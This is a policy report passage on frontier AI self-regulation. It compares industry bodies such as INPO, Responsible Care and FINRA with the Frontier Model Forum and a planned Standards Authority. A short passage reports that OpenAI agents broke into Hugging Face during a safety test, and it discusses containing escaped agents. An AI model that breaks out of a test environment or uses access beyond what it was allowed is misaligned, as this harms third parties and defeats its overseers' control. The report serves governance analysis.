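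The competition authorities were wary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Another senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

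In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust specialists the Chamber had chosen. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another admitted that without an exemption, fear of the law might discourage useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organisation could work within the existing rules.

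That fear has probably had some effect. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), suggests that the labs may have worried about how regulators would react to work on unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year on legal and practical questions before its members could share information about dangers.

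Yet the Forum's members signed their agreement without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about exemptions implies. Antitrust law also gives a company no reason to refuse to pause on its own. The law is a real obstacle to a binding agreement among rivals, but it does little to explain a weak framework or a late safety report.

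Companies unsure how antitrust law applies to a specific proposal can ask the Justice Department to review it. But they have lacked general guidance since December 2024, when the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked for views on information sharing, among other subjects.

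Congress could go further without giving the companies a general exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the more lenient rule of reason to joint research projects and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow, temporary and reviewable exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a danger. Congress could instead require developers to stop at a specified level of capability. That would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Legislators would then have to decide whether a small open-weight developer that reached the same level must stop too.

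## When has industry self-regulation raised safety in other industries?

American chemical companies and nuclear utilities both began to police themselves after a disaster. The chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Leading companies controlled and paid for both efforts, as they do at the Frontier Model Forum. Responsible Care seems to have done little about pollution, but INPO probably made reactors safer.

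### Codes without penalties

The Bhopal disaster hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to reduce its waste but could choose which waste and by how much. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have met the requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet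 glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

Frontier AI frameworks work in much the same way, since each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. King and Lenox measured each company's performance in three steps:

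1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that a plant must report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit.
2. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and compared this with what the plant did emit.
3. They averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

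Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster afterwards. In some of their models, members improved more slowly. The difference stopped being statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

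Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully report progress. But other companies began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

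A comparison like this can understate the programme's benefit. If companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, they may look worse than non-members even if the help is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join but would not directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner.

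Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to between three and four years of normal progress. The method would mislead if Dow applied in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this kind of problem, though such tests cannot rule it out completely.

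The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

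If a programme reduces accidents but not pollution, the reason is probably that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own staff, while slow emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The Frontier Model Forum has likewise been more active on threats to its members than on harm that their agents did to others.

### Adverse selection and free riding

King and Lenox suggest two main reasons why the programme failed to cut pollution. One is adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the wrong members. Membership is especially useful to a company with a poor record because it makes the company look responsible, and if joining is easy, outsiders can't use membership to tell dirty companies from clean ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Members were dirtier at the start, but King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join later. Large and well-known companies were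 also more likely to be members, presumably because they had more reputation to lose.

The other reason is free riding. Suppose that 100 equal companies share one reputation. Each clean-up costs the company that does it $10 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $20 million, split equally. The company gets back only $200,000, so it leaves the cleaning to others. If all 100 cleaned up, each would pay $10 million and gain $20 million, but without penalties no company has a reason to go first.

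The Forum asks applicants for a track record of safety, which should limit adverse selection. But it has no visible way of dealing with a member that stops making an effort on safety after joining.

Chemical companies shared a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that when one company had an accident, the share prices of other chemical companies tended to fall too. This effect grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. The programme therefore seems to have protected companies from one another's mistakes while its members were cutting pollution no faster than other companies. Investors were not necessarily fooled, because they were reacting to accidents, not pollution, and members may have been having fewer accidents.

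### What happened when outsiders began to check?

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about policies the plants had promised to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes both surveys.

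The association then met its critics' demand by requiring every member, from 2005, to hire an accredited outside auditor and renew its certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which covered 1,136 plants, found no significant reduction in accidents from certification.

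One likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental goals but set no limit on its emissions, so a company with excellent paperwork could still run a dirty plant. Certification also had less to add because government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. Vidovic and colleagues report in an earlier draft that the share covered rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002.

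AI companies promised at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors. An auditor can confirm that a company has a framework, a safety committee and a procedure for updating both without showing that its models are safe.

### Hostages of each other

Nuclear utilities had a stronger reason to worry about each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) quote the speech in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* and explain that electricity companies can burn gas or coal instead, so a country can give up nuclear power after an accident. Several European countries decided to do so after the Fukushima disaster.

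The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from McCarthy's phrase. The book describes a surprising success for self-regulation. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short account of how INPO works and considers it as a model for oil drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

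INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and whether the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim for bare compliance.

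INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain the grade at that meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had been graded 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former utility executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

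A bad grade was expensive as well as embarrassing. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost operation through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looks at the grades and charges better plants less. It also requires each utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed up INPO's self-regulation. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC had about 4,000 staff and a budget of $1 billion. INPO met with it four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

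INPO also had the money to do its job. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, an average of $3.8 million per utility. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3 million. INPO paid salaries that matched the industry's, so it could employ people who knew as much as the people they inspected.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping at work. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings with the company and wrote increasingly worried letters, but the company's response did not satisfy INPO.

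On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988 after INPO reported that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry", according to TMIA (2019), an anti-nuclear campaign group. Several other executives also lost their jobs, and utility executives learned that ignoring INPO could end their careers.

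The case also shows the limits of INPO's power, though it is usually cited as proof of that power. INPO spent more than two years trying to persuade Philadelphia Electric, and the plant kept running until the NRC, the government regulator, closed it. INPO made its largest contribution afterwards, when it criticized the company's restart plan. The NRC might have rejected the plan anyway, but the company could hardly dismiss criticism from its own industry as the work of uninformed regulators.

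### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced in a year, and by 2010 it produced around 91 per cent. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

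INPO cannot account for all of the improvement. Every utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did to find that Responsible Care was not working. The government also tightened oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Taylor and Wolak's figures for reactor output start below 50 per cent in the early 1970s, so some of the rise came before INPO existed.

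From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities also sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that both safety and output improved after the sales.

The absence of another major American accident is weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer, because such accidents are rare even with mediocre precautions. If the true rate were one for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, 104 reactors would have about a one in three chance of running for 31 years without one. INPO and the NRC also failed to notice in time that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants without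 enough rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Still, INPO's inspectors repeatedly found faults that companies had to fix, and in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them. Responsible Care has no comparable record.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Five differences probably explain most of the gap between the two bodies.

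| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, in theory | Bad grades, higher premiums, a report to the regulator |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then reviews by other companies | A team of about 20 at every site every two years |
| Damage to all from one accident | Lower reputation and share prices | Possible closure of every plant |
| A regulator ready to act | Agencies that enforced laws but not the codes | An agency that could close a plant |
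| Limited competition | Little limit, with about 1,500 companies in the industry | Regulated prices until the late 1990s |

**Sanctions** are almost entirely missing from frontier AI's own industry bodies in late 2026. The Forum does not grade its members, and no insurer appears to make its cover depend on membership. Antitrust law is part of the reason, as it was for the chemical association, because a group of competitors that punishes a member risks being sued. INPO's arrangement suggests a way around this, since INPO itself fined nobody but produced a credible grade that an insurer and a regulator acted on.

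Inspection of AI labs has begun, but on a small scale. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, while an INPO inspection took at least 100 if the whole team worked throughout. METR also focused on one question, and Anthropic could have refused to take part. METR's work was better in one respect, because it published its conclusions. INPO showed its grades only to the industry and its insurer and discussed problems privately with the NRC.

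AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO's use of borrowed staff. A reactor operator from Ohio can inspect a plant in Georgia without learning much that would help a competitor win the plant's customers. But an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. The oil spill commission heard the same worry about drilling technology. This risk makes independent evaluators more attractive for AI than inspectors from rival companies.

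How much one AI company's accident would harm the others probably depends on how serious the accident is. A catastrophe would surely bring strict rules for everyone, but a smaller accident might benefit rivals by sending them customers. Taylor and Wolak note that people regard banks as essential to the economy, which limits how severely a government can punish the whole industry after a crisis. AI may be becoming similarly essential as more businesses depend on it. Researchers could repeat Barnett and King's test by checking whether AI companies' shares fall after a competitor's accident, although many of the listed companies also have large businesses outside AI.

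Europe has a regulator ready to act, at least on paper, because the European Commission can now fine AI companies. California's fines are small for companies of this size, and no American agency licenses frontier models, so none can revoke an AI company's licence the way the NRC can revoke a nuclear plant's.

The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when the government leaves an industry to police itself. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating coal ash while electricity companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

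Competition looks like the worst fit, though the nuclear evidence on it is not clear-cut. Under regulated prices, a utility had little to gain from taking risks, yet safety did not get worse when half the reactors began to compete. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market still want to avoid safety incidents. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so being careful is also profitable. An AI company, however, can earn more by releasing a model before it has finished testing it. How hard companies compete may matter less than whether they can gain an advantage by being careless.

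Free riding is easier to control in a small group, and the Forum has only six members. In the earlier example, a company that shared its reputation with five others would get back $3.3 million of the $10 million it spent, instead of $200,000. It would still lose money by acting alone, but a modest penalty for shirking could persuade it to spend the money, and the other five would notice if it shirked.

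### Can a weak body become a strong one?

INPO took years to become strong. Rees, quoted by the oil spill commission, describes the utilities before Three Mile Island as fragmented, each behaving like an "island unto itself". INPO needed a few years to set up its inspections and about nine to establish, at Peach Bottom, that utilities had to take them seriously. The Forum was only three years old in July 2026, so its present weakness does not mean it will stay weak.

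But INPO gained its authority in an industry that feared closure, under a regulator with the power to close plants. Time and good intentions are evidently not enough, since Responsible Care added peer reviews and then outside audits over 16 years without a measurable improvement in emissions.

Private regulatory bodies can also tighten some rules while weakening others. Buchanan and Barnett (2022), in *Inside the Velvet Glove*, followed a Canadian mining programme called Towards Sustainable Mining. The programme became unstable when companies began to benefit less from taking part, and its requirements then changed in two ways. *Hollowing* relaxed the requirements that burdened companies most, and *fortifying* tightened requirements that burdened them little. These changes kept the programme together, but Buchanan and Barnett warn that they can make such a body less able to deal with the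 problem it exists to solve.

This describes some of what has happened to AI companies' promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which could have cost it billions of dollars, and began publishing risk reports, which cost far less. Judged by page count, the policy would look stronger. Yet cheap requirements can matter, since one of those reports gave METR something to challenge shortly before Anthropic changed its position on its own threshold.

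Critics had a similar effect in the chemical industry. Andrew King says a federal government report found that his research with Lenox had a direct role in reforming Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). He and Lenox could do that research only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". No comparable public database records frontier AI companies' near misses, failed tests or escaped agents, and the Forum has argued that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. A legal duty to report such events might strengthen the industry's bodies more than any change the companies made to those bodies.

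Outsiders can also lose influence. The chemical association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and ended the panel's successor in 2006, according to a former member's essay, Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*. The Forum appears never to have set up the advisory board it promised.

### Protecting incumbents by making them safer

According to field theory, governance units protect incumbents' interests, and both Responsible Care and INPO did. Responsible Care reduced the damage that one company's accident did to the others. INPO helped keep the nuclear industry in business when another meltdown might have ended it, and its members' reactors produced far more electricity. The fact that a body serves incumbents is therefore very weak evidence about whether it improves safety.

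It is more useful to ask what the incumbents need protection from. Chemical companies needed protection from a bad reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can try to improve public perception instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities needed to prevent a meltdown, which advertising could not have hidden. AI companies face both kinds of threat. They have good reason to prevent an obvious catastrophe, but when harms are gradual or hard to trace to a particular model, managing perceptions may be cheaper than preventing them.

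Peach Bottom also shows that the interests of incumbents as a group can conflict with those of a single incumbent. The other utilities helped force out Philadelphia Electric's executives because a badly run plant endangered them all. In frontier AI, no leading company has publicly supported a penalty for another through the Forum. If one did, that would be strong evidence that the Forum had begun to work as INPO does, even though the motive would still be self-interest.

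Many opponents of nuclear power wanted the plants closed, which became harder to achieve as the industry became safer. An AI version of INPO could likewise make each new model less dangerous while weakening the case for a pause. Safety advocates who want better precautions would therefore have more reason to welcome it than those who want development to stop.

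## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be any different?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would do more than the Frontier Model Forum does. It would write rules for testing models and decide who is qualified to audit them. The three companies based it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes from federal law, and the companies now plan to set up their body without the government oversight they originally wanted.

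### Why the labs asked for a regulator

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal. An executive order that month had outlined a voluntary review system, and by early July officials were negotiating release standards with the companies, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

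Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious proposal on 14 July. Developers would submit their frontier models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts, federal oversight and funding mostly from industry.

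Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The plan's backers hoped to satisfy both banks that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies that found the government unpredictable.

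The leading labs had a selfish reason to want a regulator, so we can't treat their request for oversight as a sacrifice. Published tests would limit what officials could demand at short notice. Predictable rules can also be good for safety, since a company can prepare for a test it knows about.

During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times later reported, citing internal emails, that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, credits the hack with starting the industry's latest push on safety. The hack also led to a proposed class action in California, whose backers argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

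### How federal oversight dropped out

On 4 August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to let the government review frontier models under a voluntary framework. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders could not see which models it covered or what thresholds it used. Smaller labs were unhappy about this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

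The White House had also drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which had in effect shelved the order by the end of the summer.

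Both explanations could be true, since Huang advises President Trump informally. But the reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is hard to know how much two executives' objections mattered in an administration that already disliked regulation. Huang has said that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia also sells most of the chips that AI developers use, so it could lose sales if a regulator slowed those developers down.

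A simple version of field theory does not easily explain this episode, because the incumbents disagreed. Three leading labs wanted federal oversight, and the heads of two other giant companies opposed it. Goldstone and Useem had criticized the theory for neglecting this kind of conflict among elites.

It also bears on whether self-regulation prevents legislation. In Lyon's account, governments and companies turn to voluntary agreements after political opposition has defeated something stronger, which is roughly what happened here. The new body could still make a law less likely later, if legislators believe it has solved the problem.

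OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Representatives of the three companies had been meeting regularly since July, before Dario Amodei's public call on 12 September for companies to coordinate. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the talks began before his call. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

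Five days later the same three companies signed the White House accord, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Zuckerberg and Huang accepted outside audits in principle, though there was no regulator to require them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

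On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that had agreed to ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, had drafted the principles after King Charles held a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. By 4 December, the founders of the Standards Authority appear not to have announced a charter, a chief executive, a list of members or a launch date.

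### What would the Standards Authority do?

The working group has discussed four main tasks, according to 李:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how the labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The third task could stop companies from deciding for themselves what their promises mean, as Google and OpenAI have done. A common standard could define a model as released once the public can use it, and require the safety report the same day. A company could still break the rule, but it would find it harder to deny doing so.

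Certifying auditors would also fill a gap, because somebody has to decide who counts as an outside auditor under the White House accord. The Standards Authority could set common terms for access and publication, which METR had to negotiate for itself with Anthropic. But it could also approve only the firms its founders are comfortable with.

Testing before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model. None of the four tasks clearly covers how a company should contain a model during testing. Rules on reporting incidents would still help other companies learn from an escape, and might help the public if the reports were published.

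The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the increasingly complicated tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement its testing. If both bodies tested the same model and disagreed, its developer could publicise the more favourable result, so the two bodies would need to agree in advance on who tests what.

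Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, but thought the Standards Authority's rules might apply to them if their models became capable enough. A private body can't impose rules on a company that hasn't agreed to them, so applying them to Meta would require its consent or the government's help.

The group has considered several possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The three companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Some of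 these people had not been formally approached. Barnes could give safety advocates a voice in the new body, but if she joined, METR might find it harder to assess the founding companies independently.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

Congress passed a law in 1938 that let associations of stockbrokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

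Brokers could at first stay out of the NASD, but those who did found it hard to compete. The 1938 law allowed the association to forbid its members to give non-members the trade discounts they gave one another, so non-members had to pay the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC publishes proposed changes for comment and generally has to approve them. FINRA's board has more governors from outside the industry than from within it. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm generally cannot go on selling securities to the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

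The SEC's supervision also protects self-regulators from antitrust lawsuits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to the firms of Harold Silver, a Dallas broker, and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. But in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let exchanges fix commissions because the SEC did supervise those. If the Standards Authority refused to certify an auditor without a fair hearing, and no agency could review the decision, it would look more like the exchange in *Silver*.

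Courts may even require government review before a private regulator can use its harshest penalty. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body could not use government-backed powers to put it out of business without such a review.

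The Standards Authority, as described so far, lacks most of these features.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC | No government oversight |
| Board | Outsiders outnumber industry members | Not set out |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
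| Appeals | To the SEC, then a court | Not set out |

### How well has FINRA worked?

Legal powers did not stop FINRA's predecessor from favouring its most powerful members. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The extra 12.5 cents cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares $125.

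The NASD was responsible for policing these dealers. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules against them and that the dealers had too much influence over its regulation. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million to improve its supervision. Field theory would predict that a governance unit like the NASD would protect incumbents. But two academics could discover the problem because they had data on the dealers' prices, and the SEC, a government agency, had the power to make the NASD change.

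Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined FINRA's more recent record in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), which covered all registered financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, rising to more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

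About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, so about 72 in every 100 remained in the industry. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already.

These figures show that compulsory membership and the power to expel people don't guarantee a strict regulator. They don't show that FINRA is useless, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without it. Egan and colleagues could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. An AI body that kept its members' incidents confidential would be much harder to judge.

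### What if a member walks out?

A voluntary body can't impose a penalty that costs a member more than leaving would. Suppose membership of the Standards Authority is worth $20 million to a developer because it reassures customers and officials. If the Standards Authority orders the developer to delay a model for 30 days while auditors finish their tests, and the delay would cost $100 million, the developer would do better to resign. The threat of a $50 million fine wouldn't change that, since the developer could resign without paying.

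If leaving cost the developer $500 million, it would accept the delay. The NASD's rule on discounts gave brokers a similar reason to join long before membership was compulsory, and their insurer's requirements give nuclear utilities one too. Banks could refuse to buy from AI developers that the Standards Authority had not certified, or the federal government could require certification for its own contracts. The founders could also agree by contract to pay fines even if they left, although they might need antitrust advice first because they would be rivals enforcing penalties against one another.

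Lawsuits could give the standards some force too. If the Standards Authority published a rule on containing agents and a company ignored it, someone harmed by an escaped agent could cite the rule as evidence that the company was careless. A company that followed the rule could cite that in its defence, but American courts don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing two barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

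### Is it better to start without the government?

The best argument for the private plan is that a government alternative may not exist for several years. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI (Duball). The Standards Authority could open in months and could change a test within weeks of discovering a new danger, while an agency often has to propose a rule, take comments and defend it in court.

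Expertise is another advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written partly by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, says that the ability to test frontier models has increasingly moved to private companies. A body that matched those companies' salaries could hire some of their testers. Americans who distrust the government might also prefer a private body to a federal agency that a president could use against companies he disliked.

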